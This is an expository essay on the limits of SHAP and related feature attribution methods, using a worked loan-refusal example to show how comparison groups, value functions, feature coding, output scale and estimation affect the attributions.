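# Limits of Post Hoc Feature Attribution for Explaining Automated Decisions

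## What feature attribution is and how SHAP computes it

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of statistical and machine-learning models. For a given output, such as a credit score, an attribution method assigns each input a number, which readers take as that input's share in the result. Lenders, insurers, employers and public bodies use these numbers to explain automated decisions about people. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

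Most of these decisions have the same skeleton. An organisation holds some facts about a person, and the facts that go into the model are its features: income, age, a word in a document. The model turns the features into a number, the score. A cut-off, the threshold, turns the score into a decision. Suppose a lender uses only two features. I is 1 for an applicant with a high income and 0 otherwise. R is 1 for an applicant with a clean repayment record and 0 otherwise. The model is:

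Score = 10 + 40I + 20R + 20IR

The last term adds 20 points only for applicants who have both advantages. The lender approves anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant with a low income and a clean record scores 30, so the lender refuses the loan.

What counts as a good explanation of that refusal depends on who wants it. The applicant may want to understand which facts counted and in which direction. Or the applicant may want recourse, meaning something to change so that the next application succeeds. An applicant who thinks the decision was wrong, perhaps because the lender holds a false record, may want to contest it and have it reversed. An auditor may instead want to know how the model treats some group of people over thousands of cases. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) lists debugging, detecting discrimination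 and advising on recourse among the uses researchers have proposed for explanation methods. Raymond Sheh, who works on AI risk management at Johns Hopkins University, gave US insurance regulators a longer list in February 2026, including regulatory compliance and assigning blame. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh (2026) tells the regulators to ask, for each purpose, whether a correlation is enough or a true cause is needed.

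One way to get an explanation is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. The lender's formula is one such interpretable model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call this readability "transparency" and reserve "explainability" for techniques that explain a model's predictions, often using only queries to the model. Those techniques are for black-box models, whose workings are hidden from the person asking or too complex to follow. For example, even the engineers who trained a neural network with millions of weights can't follow its workings.

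Most such techniques are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has been trained. Feature attribution is one form. Others include counterfactual explanations, which state what changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, and surrogate models, which are simple models that approximate the complex one. An explanation is local if it concerns one output for one person, and global if it describes how the model behaves overall. SHAP values are post hoc and local, although developers often combine thousands of them to describe the model's overall behavior.

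### Shapley's rule for sharing a joint result

SHAP's arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published an answer to the question of how much of what a group produces is due to each member. Roth's *Introduction to the Shapley Value* describes it as a proposal to put a number on the "value" of playing a game.

Shapley restated the definition for economists in a 1967 paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. The players join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each player's credit is the amount the joint result grows when that player joins, and a player's value is their average credit over all the orders.

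Sheh's slides use the example of a kayak with three seats. In an hour, Alice alone paddles 5 km, Bob 4 km and Carol 6 km. Alice and Bob together cover 7 km, Alice and Carol 8 km, Bob and Carol 7 km, and all three 9 km. Alice's share of the 9 km is the average distance she adds across the six possible orders of getting in. She adds 5 km when she gets in first (two orders), 3 km when she gets in second after Bob (one order), 2 km when she gets in second after Carol (one order) and 2 km when she gets in last (two orders). Her average is 19/6, or about 3.17 km. The same calculation gives Bob about 2.17 km and Carol about 3.67 km, and the three shares add up to 9 km.

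The general formula does the same thing for any number of players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

N is the set of all n players, and $\phi_i$ is the value of player i. S is a coalition, or group of players, that does not contain i, and the sum runs over all such coalitions, including the empty one. The value function v gives the result each coalition would achieve by itself, so the difference in the large brackets is what i adds by joining S. The fraction weights this difference by the probability that, in a random order of all the players, exactly the members of S come before i. Of the n! possible orders, there are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after.

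With n players, the weights of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1/n. In the kayak, for example, the empty boat and the boat with both other paddlers each have a weight of one third. Sheh explains the weighting as favouring bigger teams, so that explanation is mistaken.

Why take this average and not some other? Shapley's justification was a proof that only one rule has certain properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the usual modern list of four:

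- Efficiency: the values add up to the result of the whole team.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the results of one game are the sum of the results of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in those two.

Shapley's 1953 list had three axioms. Sobolev explains in the encyclopedia article *Shapley value* that the original efficiency axiom already covered the null player.

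The proof of uniqueness splits any game into simple pieces, one for each group of players, where a piece pays out only if the whole group is present. Players outside the group are null players and get nothing from that piece. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency together force an equal split among them. By additivity, each player's total is the sum of their shares across the pieces, so only one allocation is possible. An important consequence for models is that when two players produce something only jointly, each gets half of it by convention, regardless of the mechanism that joined them.

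### From players to features

SHAP applies the rule to a model by treating the features as the players and the score as the joint result. The value function v(S) must then give the model's output when only the features in S are known. When no features are known, the best guess is the average score, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. When all of them are known, the output is the person's actual score. By efficiency, the attributions must add up to the difference between the actual score and the base value. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as each feature's contribution to the "deviation" from the average prediction.

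Sarpong and Commey trace the idea to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who explained individual predictions as a sum of feature contributions before Lundberg and Lee did, and who proposed random sampling to avoid going through every subset. Lundberg and Lee unified six existing methods by showing that they all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. One of the six is LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case. Lundberg and Lee then proved that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, means that the constant and the attributions must add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a developer changes a model so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's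 attribution must not go down.

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP estimates the output "when only the features in S are known" by averaging the model's output over the values that the unknown features take in a comparison group, the set of cases against which the individual's score is compared. There are several ways to do this averaging, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that they can give very different results. Choosing among them is part of choosing v, and Shapley's theorem gives a single answer only after someone has made that choice.

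### The refused loan, worked in full

In the lender example, assume that high and low incomes are equally common among applicants, as are clean and blemished records, and that income and record are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that when features are independent, filling in the unknown features from their overall distribution gives the same answer as filling them in from their distribution given the known features. Both methods therefore give the same SHAP values in this example.

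Four applicants, one of each type, score 10, 30, 50 and 90, and the average is 45. The refused applicant has I = 0 and R = 1. The value function needs four entries:

- Nothing known: 45.
- Only the low income known: the record is clean half the time, so the average is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20.
- Only the clean record known: the income is high half the time, so the average of 30 and 90 is 60.
- Both known: 30.

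If income comes first, it moves the expected score from 45 to 20 (−25), and the record then moves it from 20 to 30 (+10). If the record comes first, it moves the expected score from 45 to 60 (+15), and income then moves it from 60 to 30 (−30). Averaging the two orders gives −27.5 for income and +12.5 for the record. These sum to −15, the difference between the score of 30 and the average of 45.

The same calculation works for the other three applicants:

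| Applicant | Score | Decision | Income attribution | Record attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, blemished record | 10 | Refusal | −22.5 | −12.5 |
| Low income, clean record | 30 | Refusal | −27.5 | +12.5 |
| High income, blemished record | 50 | Approval | +22.5 | −17.5 |
| High income, clean record | 90 | Approval | +27.5 | +17.5 |

In "income: −27.5", the attribution compares the applicant's low income with an unknown income, which is high half the time. SHAP averages that comparison over two situations, one where the record is known and one where it isn't. No loan applicant is in either situation. The figure is easy to misread as the number of points the applicant would gain with a high income, but that gain would be 60 points, for a score of 90. The attribution also depends on the value of another feature, so the same low income has an attribution of −27.5 for one applicant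 and −22.5 for another.

Shapley distinguished a fair share from the effect of a change. One example in the 1967 paper is a landlord whose peasants work a cornfield. The Shapley value gives each peasant a share of the crop. In a competitive market, each peasant would instead earn a wage equal to what one more worker adds once everybody is in the field. Shapley pointed out that the wage can be higher or lower than the share, depending on how output grows with labour.

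Lundberg and Lee give an even starker example, though they used it to make a different point. They invented a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. To explain the score of a patient with both symptoms, SHAP starts from a healthy patient and adds the symptoms in each order. The first symptom adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's average contribution is +1. Yet curing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people online to divide the credit for the score between the two symptoms, the most common answer agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods. This is decent evidence, though from a small sample, that Shapley's rule matches how people share out credit, but it doesn't justify reading the attributions as predictions of what a change would do.

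The loan calculation also leaves out the threshold. The applicant needed 50 points and fell 20 short, but the attributions add up to −15 because they measure the distance from the average applicant's score, which is also below the threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold to 25, it would approve this loan, but the attributions would still be −27.5 and +12.5.

At a threshold of 50, the lender approves exactly the applicants with high incomes, so the repayment record makes no difference to any decision. It still has a sizeable attribution in every row of the table.

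One could apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average is then 0.5, the refused applicant's outcome is 0, and the attributions are −0.5 for income and zero for the record. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they explain different outputs for the same lender and applicant. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements in standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes. The most important feature and the sign of an attribution could both change depending on whether they explained the probability, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a common scale for scores) or the final decision. An organisation that provides SHAP values therefore needs to say which output they explain, and the score may be the wrong output for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

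### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A different group of methods, common for neural networks, starts from calculus. The gradient of a model with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay put. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a chosen baseline input b to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

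$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 g_i\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\, dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the model with respect to feature i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

The averaging corrects a flaw in plain gradients. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature increases and then levels off, the gradient in the flat region is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would attribute none of the rise to the feature. Integrated Gradients includes the rise, and its attributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

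Integrated Gradients is related to SHAP but can disagree with it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Shapley's rule assigns half to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

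### What the method does deliver

Once the model, the comparison group and the value function are fixed, exact SHAP values add up to the full difference between one score and the average. This is useful when the score itself matters. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. If a customer's premium is above the average, the insurer can break the whole difference down by feature. Computing exact values requires evaluating the value function for every subset of the features, or $2^n$ subsets for $n$ features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. For models with more features, software usually relies on estimates or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

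For simple enough models the attributions also give back the model's own terms. Lundberg and Lee state the result for a linear model with independent features. If feature i has weight $w_i$, its attribution is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

which is the weight times the distance between the person's value and the average value. Remove the joint term from the lender's formula, so that the score is 10 + 40I + 20R. The average is now 40, the same applicant still scores 30, and the attributions are −20 for income and +10 for the record. Divide −20 by the distance of −0.5 and out comes 40, the number of points that a high income is worth to every applicant. With the joint term back in place, the same division gives 55. A high income is really worth 60 points to an applicant with a clean record and 40 to one without, so 55 is true of nobody.

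The guarantee also holds for some nonlinear models. In a generalised additive model, each feature has its own curve, of any shape, and the score is the sum of the curves. If SHAP fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution, a feature adds the same amount in every order, whichever other features are known. That amount is the feature's attribution, and it equals the height of the curve at the person's value minus the curve's average height. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP recovers models of this kind. When they plot the estimated SHAP values for one feature over the model's true curve for it, the points lie almost exactly on the curve.

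It is unclear how much confidence SHAP's success on simple models justifies. Günther and colleagues, who include Bordt and von Luxburg, call such results reassuring sanity checks but add that people need explanations most when the model is complex. A lender with a linear model could just publish its points table. Still, SHAP passes a necessary test, because a method that failed on models whose workings everyone can see would deserve no trust on other models.

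SHAP is also practical because it only requires running the model on inputs and observing the outputs. A developer can therefore produce the same kind of chart for a neural network, a large collection of decision trees or a regression, and compare them. Sheh's slides show the two standard charts. A waterfall plot shows how the attributions for a single case add up from the average output to the final output. In one insurance example, a driver's age of 25 adds 0.279 to the output. A beeswarm plot shows the attributions for many cases, with one row per feature, so readers can quickly see which features have large attributions and whether high values raise or lower the output.

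For developers, the strongest case for feature attribution is probably that it shows them what to investigate. A developer who sees large attributions on a feature that should be irrelevant can inspect the data, retrain the model or run further tests, so the attribution only has to be a good lead. An applicant with a refusal letter can do none of those things, so the attribution has to be correct in the sense in which the applicant understands it.

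Even a perfect attribution describes the model, not necessarily the world. Sheh notes that an explanation that reflects the model faithfully but makes no sense in reality is a good explanation of a potentially bad model. If two features are strongly correlated and the model relies on the wrong one, a good attribution will put the weight on the wrong one too. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference distribution, and that the results are causal effects only under certain assumptions about how the data arose. Authors rarely state these assumptions, and the data satisfy them even more rarely.

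The loan example raises two causal questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how income affects the score. Changing I from 0 to 1 in the formula adds 60 points to this applicant's score, which anyone with access to the model can check. The second is whether a higher income would make this person more likely to repay, which is a question about the applicant rather than the model. The lender's model may have picked up income because it causes repayment, or because it is correlated with something else that does, such as savings or a stable job. The attribution would be −27.5 in either case.

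## How the comparison group, missing values and feature coding change the result

The refused applicant's income attribution of −27.5 depends on choices made before the calculation. The analysis compares the applicant with all other applicants, uses a chosen method to fill in unknown features, records income only as high or low, and explains the score in points. Changing any of these choices could change the attribution, even though the applicant and the refusal stay the same.

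### The comparison group

Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with approved applicants who have clean records. They all have I = 1 and R = 1 and score 90, so the expected score is 90 before anything is known about the applicant. Knowing only that the applicant's income is low reduces it to 30, and knowing only that the record is clean leaves it at 90. Income reduces the expected score from 90 to 30 whichever feature is revealed first, so its attribution is −60 and the record's is 0.

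Other comparison groups give other answers for the same applicant:

| Comparison group | Average score | Income attribution | Record attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | −27.5 | +12.5 |
| Refused applicants | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| Approved applicants | 70 | −55 | +15 |
| Approved, with a blemished record | 50 | −50 | +30 |
| Approved, with a clean record | 90 | −60 | 0 |

In the row for refused applicants, income gets zero, although at a threshold of 50 income alone decides who gets a loan. The arithmetic is correct, but the result isn't what the applicant wanted to know. Everyone in that group has a low income, so income can't account for why this applicant scored 10 points more than the group's average.

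*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately, and that developers shouldn't treat it as a technical detail. It also builds attributions from comparisons with one reference case at a time, which is useful because an average can hide differences between those comparisons. In the table, the record's +15 against approved applicants is the average of +30 and 0, and no individual approved applicant gives +15.

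The usual comparison is with the average score over everybody, which in the loan example is 45, a score nobody gets. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, read SHAP values as an answer to "why this score rather than the average score?" and point out that there may be no possible case with the average score.

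For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a single reference case that has the same values for features the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the whole difference in score is assigned to features the applicant can change, such as not having a high school diploma. This is sensible for advising the applicant on what to do next, but unsuitable for detecting age discrimination, because age would get zero however heavily the model penalised it.

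### Filling in the unknown features

There are two main rules for filling in the features that the value function treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP draws them from their overall distribution in the comparison group, whatever the known ones are:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the person's own values on the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ for values of the remaining features drawn at random. Observational SHAP, which many authors call conditional, draws the unknown features only from cases that match the person on the known ones:

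$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The two rules gave the same answer for the refused loan because income and record were independent. Now suppose they're correlated: 90% of applicants have either a high income and a clean record or a low income and a blemished one. High and low incomes are still equally common, as are clean and blemished records. Suppose also that the model uses only income, so the score is 60I. The applicant again has a low income and a clean record, and scores 0, compared with an average of 30.

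Under the observational rule, the value function is:

- Nothing known: 30.
- Only the low income known: 0.
- Only the clean record known: 90% of applicants with clean records have high incomes, so the expected score is 54.
- Both known: 0.

If income comes first, it contributes −30 and the record contributes nothing. If the record comes first, it contributes +24 and income then contributes −54. The averages are −42 for income and +12 for the record, so the applicant gets 12 points for a feature the model never uses. Under the interventional rule, knowing only the record leaves the expected score at 30, so the attributions are −30 for income and 0 for the record.

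The interventional numbers look better here, but they ignore how income and record are related. When only the low income is known, the software gives the applicant a clean record half the time, although only one low-income applicant in ten has one. This does no harm if the model ignores the record, but it can with other models. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that a developer created by multiplying two others. If those two are fixed and the product is drawn at random, nearly every draw is a case that cannot exist. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them are extrapolations, and the attribution is calculated partly from these outputs. Kumar and colleagues also describe how Slack and co-authors exploited this with models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanation looks fair.

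Suppose, as an extreme case, that income and record always agree. The models 60I, 60R and 30I + 30R then give identical scores to every applicant who exists. For an applicant with a low income and a blemished record, interventional SHAP gives income and record −30 and 0 under 60I, 0 and −30 under 60R, and −15 each under 30I + 30R. Observational SHAP gives −15 each under all three. The interventional values differ only because the models would give different scores to applicants whose income and record disagree, and no such applicants exist. But an auditor can't determine from the observational values which of the two features a model uses.

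Under the interventional rule, software can draw the unknown features together from real cases or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice matters, using a model that multiplies two features. Both features are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. When both are 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5 over real cases but 0.25 over separate draws, so even the total of the attributions changes, from 0.5 to 0.75.

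### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational rule, but their general-purpose software approximated it with the interventional rule by assuming that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional rule is the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation by estimating the observational version were making it worse.

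Their argument is causal. They distinguish a person's real income from the number entered into the program. To find out how that number affects the output, one sets it by hand. This doesn't change the other inputs, so they should be drawn from their overall distribution. The method requires knowing only that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program.

I think this argument is stronger than the experiments that accompany it. Janzing and colleagues computed interventional and observational SHAP values for linear models and found the interventional values closer to the true attributions. But they defined the true attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is the interventional SHAP value for a linear model, so the experiments could not have favored the observational version.

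Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten available features. Observational SHAP still gave the other seven non-zero attributions. The method also depends on finding cases that match the person, and with continuous measurements there may be none. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, the first feature considered narrows the data to that patient and receives the whole attribution, so averaging over all the orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

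The case for the observational version rests largely on proxies, features that carry information about other features. Under redlining, American lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, which shut out many Black borrowers. If a model did the same using address but not race, interventional SHAP would give race zero credit, whereas observational SHAP can give it some. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received substantial credit even though the model had never used it, because it's correlated with features in the model. They concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

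Kumar and colleagues show that when unused features can get credit, the choice of which ones to list affects the numbers. If the lender's file in the earlier example (the model 60I with 90% agreement) holds income twice, as annual and monthly figures that always match, observational SHAP gives −19 to each copy of income and +8 to the record, instead of −42 and +12. The two copies together get −38, so the total for income changes as well as the figure for the record. If one of the matching features were race and the other something innocuous, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures depending on whether they listed both. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22.

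Chen and colleagues reply that the choice between the two versions should depend on the use, because interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and observational SHAP is "true to the data". In one experiment, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, in the order suggested by the SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In a second experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40.

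The loan result is a bit less impressive than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues used a model that is linear in the log-odds, and they note that for linear models the interventional ranking starts with the feature whose reset changes the output most. Real applicants also can't reset one feature at a time. In the gene experiment, interventional SHAP did about as well as observational SHAP once they switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

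The distinction also helps in interpreting a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026). They generated data with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of those features plus noise. They then fitted four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, and repeated this 500 times. When the features were independent, the rankings nearly matched the true weights. When the features were mildly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.20 between pairs, the typical rank agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), and in some runs it was negative.

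Their test, though, compared attributions with the weights that generated the data, not with what the fitted models did. If a model shifted weight from one feature to a correlated one, SHAP would fail the test by reporting this accurately. The result is therefore evidence against reading attributions as the real drivers of default, but much weaker evidence on whether they describe the lender's model. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and reporting one figure per group, but they admit that even defining the groups can become a research task when many variables are correlated.

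*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the value function multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so that implausible combinations have little influence. The attributions then add up to a difference between two such products instead of a number of points on the score, which seems a serious drawback in an explanation meant for an applicant.

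The interventional version looks like the better default for explaining a lender's decision, because at least it never attributes any of the decision to a feature the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it for models built from decision trees, with the observational version as a supplement when the correlations are structural and meaningful. Neither version is enough to rule out that a model uses a proxy.

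### Adding causal knowledge

Another response is to tell the method which features cause which. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) drops Shapley's symmetry condition and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. With the model 60I and 90% agreement, the attributions then depend on the causal direction. If a high income helps people keep a clean record, income must come first, and the attributions are −30 for income and 0 for the record. If a clean record helps people get better-paid jobs, the record must come first, and the attributions are −54 for income and +24 for the record. If neither causes the other, both orders count, and the attributions are again −42 and +12.

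So the user has to know something about applicants' lives that can't be learned from the model or the correlation. Frye and colleagues don't require a complete causal model, and partial knowledge of the order is enough to rule out some permutations. Kumar and colleagues still consider sensitivity to this prior knowledge a significant limitation. Cickovic and Serafino add that causal versions of SHAP need a well-specified causal graph (a diagram of what influences what), which most practical projects don't have. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also holds that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context.

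Researchers disagree about what an attribution should explain. Janzing and colleagues want the causal effect of an input on a program's output, which requires no knowledge of the outside world, while Frye and colleagues want the explanation to account for how the features arose. An applicant who disputes a lender's calculation needs the first kind of explanation. One who wants to know what caused the inputs behind a low score needs something like the second, but a lender will seldom have the evidence to provide it.

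### How features are coded

People who prepare data choose whether to store age in years or in bands, and that choice can change how much weight an explanation gives to age. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using US census survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age in years had a weight of 0.99 and ranked first among the features. Hwang and colleagues then sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of their band, without changing the classifier. For the same person, age's weight fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

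Banding can reduce a feature's attribution by removing differences between the person and the comparison group. Hwang and colleagues imagine a 30-year-old loan applicant who is young compared with most people in the lender's data. If the lender recodes age as "below 50" or "50 and above", the applicant has the same value as most other people, and age receives little attribution.

A company could do this on purpose. Hwang and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the band boundaries that pushed age furthest down the ranking, again without changing the classifier. For about 89% to 95% of people, depending on the number of bands, the attributions still added up to the original decision. Race was even easier to hide. In a second data set, on public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched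 the decision. Matching the decision is a weak check because it only requires the total to fall on the right side of the decision threshold. Attributions can pass it even when most of the credit has shifted from age to other features.

Hwang and colleagues also report larger shifts, of up to 20 places in the ranking, after retraining the classifier on the recoded data. These shifts are harder to interpret because the retrained model may really have relied less on age.

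### Probability or log-odds

Many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome add up the contributions of their features on the log-odds scale, then convert the total to a probability. SHAP can explain either number. Kumar and Chandran found that the top feature can differ between the two, and this result is easy to reproduce.

Suppose that an applicant with a low income and a blemished record has even odds of repaying. A clean record multiplies the odds by 9 and a high income multiplies them by 19. The four types of applicant, equally common, then have repayment probabilities of 50%, 90% (clean record only), 95% (high income only) and 99.4%. For the applicant with a low income and a clean record, the attributions are:

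| Output explained | Income | Record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1.47 | +1.10 | −0.37 |
| Probability, in percentage points | −9.2 | +15.6 | +6.4 |

Switching from log-odds to probability changes the most important feature from income to the record, and moves the applicant from below average to above average. Probabilities flatten out near 100%, so a high income adds little to the probability for someone who already has a clean record, but it always adds the same amount to the log-odds. Developers may prefer log-odds because this kind of model is additive on that scale. Applicants are more likely to understand a probability, but they would need to know that the explanation uses one.

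### What a provider has to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It covers the choices above: the output and its scale, what counts as a feature and how features are grouped, the comparison group, and the value function. It also covers whether anyone altered the figures for display, for example by rescaling them or dropping the minus signs. They treat dependence on the comparison group as a defect only when the provider doesn't name the group or presents the result as the only possible one.

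The lender could briefly tell the refused applicant that the score was 30 and the threshold 50, and that the attributions divide the 15-point gap between this score and the average for all applicants. It could add that values for unknown features were drawn from the overall distribution, and state where the line between high and low income lies. The applicant could then at least interpret the figure of −27.5.

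An auditor needs more, including the original data before any recoding. In the audit that Hwang and colleagues describe, the company provides data it has already sorted into bands, and the auditor cannot work out from the bands what the attribution for age in years would have been.

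## How attributions are estimated and how closely they approximate the model

Once a lender has fixed the output, the comparison group and the value function, each feature has exactly one correct SHAP value. Most software only estimates that value, and more computing time improves the estimate. But even exact values only approximate the model, because a list of attributions is far simpler than the model itself.

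### What exact values cost

The number of subsets in the Shapley formula doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for 10 features to about a billion for 30. Each subset also requires an average over the comparison group, so with 30 features and 100 comparison cases, explaining a single refusal would take about 100 billion runs of the model.

SHAP values are easy to compute for some models. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for a linear regression or a decision tree. For a tree, it is the sum of the scores at the leaves (the tree's end points), each weighted by the chance that a case lands there. For logistic regression and a common type of neural network, computing SHAP values is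 #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. No known method solves such problems in a time that stays manageable as they grow.

The logistic regression result applies to the predicted probability. On the log-odds scale the same model is linear, so its SHAP values can be calculated with the short formula for linear models. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether an exact calculation is feasible, and it can also change the ranking of the features.

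When features are correlated, the value function matters too. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked through many combinations of model, data and SHAP version. Together with the earlier proofs, their results give this picture, where "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially:

| Model | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP on a real data set |
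|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Hard |
| Single decision tree | Fast | Hard |
| Many trees, scores added up | Fast | Hard |
| Many trees, majority vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

Explaining the trees' majority decision takes much more computation than explaining their summed score. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an exact method for voting trees, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of trees, and real ensembles often have hundreds.

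These are worst-case results, and a particular model can be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the subsets of features into groups and calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's output within each group. It then keeps splitting the groups whose bounds are far apart. If the network behaves linearly within a group, the bounds meet and the method doesn't have to evaluate the subsets one by one. The standard software ran out of memory beyond $2^{20}$ subsets, whereas this method found exact values for a problem with $2^{25}$ subsets in about five minutes. With $2^{60}$ subsets, it took 13 seconds to bound each attribution to within 10% of the network's output. It failed to produce tight bounds on three other data sets, all with fewer than 60 features. On these tabular data sets, the method raised the limit for exact values from about 20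 features to about 25. It can handle many more features when many subsets give the same output. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, with each image divided into 64 patches, it found the exact values in 34 seconds.

### Sampling the orders

The simplest estimate comes from the random sampling that Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed. To estimate the income attribution of the refused applicant, who has a low income and a clean record, the software does the following:

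1. It picks a random case from the comparison group and a random order of the features.
2. Starting from that case, it replaces the values with the refused applicant's, one feature at a time in the chosen order.
3. It notes how much the score changes when it replaces the income.
4. It repeats this many times and averages the changes.

With the lender's original formula and independent features, half of the draws give 0 because the random case also has a low income. Three-eighths give −60 and one-eighth give −40. The average over all possible draws is −27.5, which is the interventional SHAP value, so the estimate is correct on average.

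The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. One draw has a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the average of n draws has a typical error of 28/√n points, or 2.8 points after 100 draws and 0.28 after 10,000.

Suppose the lender used another feature whose true attribution was −26.5, with draws that varied just as much. With 100 draws for each feature, the typical error in the difference between the two is about 4 points, and the true difference is only 1 point. The wrong feature would come out ahead in about 40% of runs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of draws per feature needed to tell two features apart:

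$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\phi_1 - \phi_2}\right)^2 (\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$$

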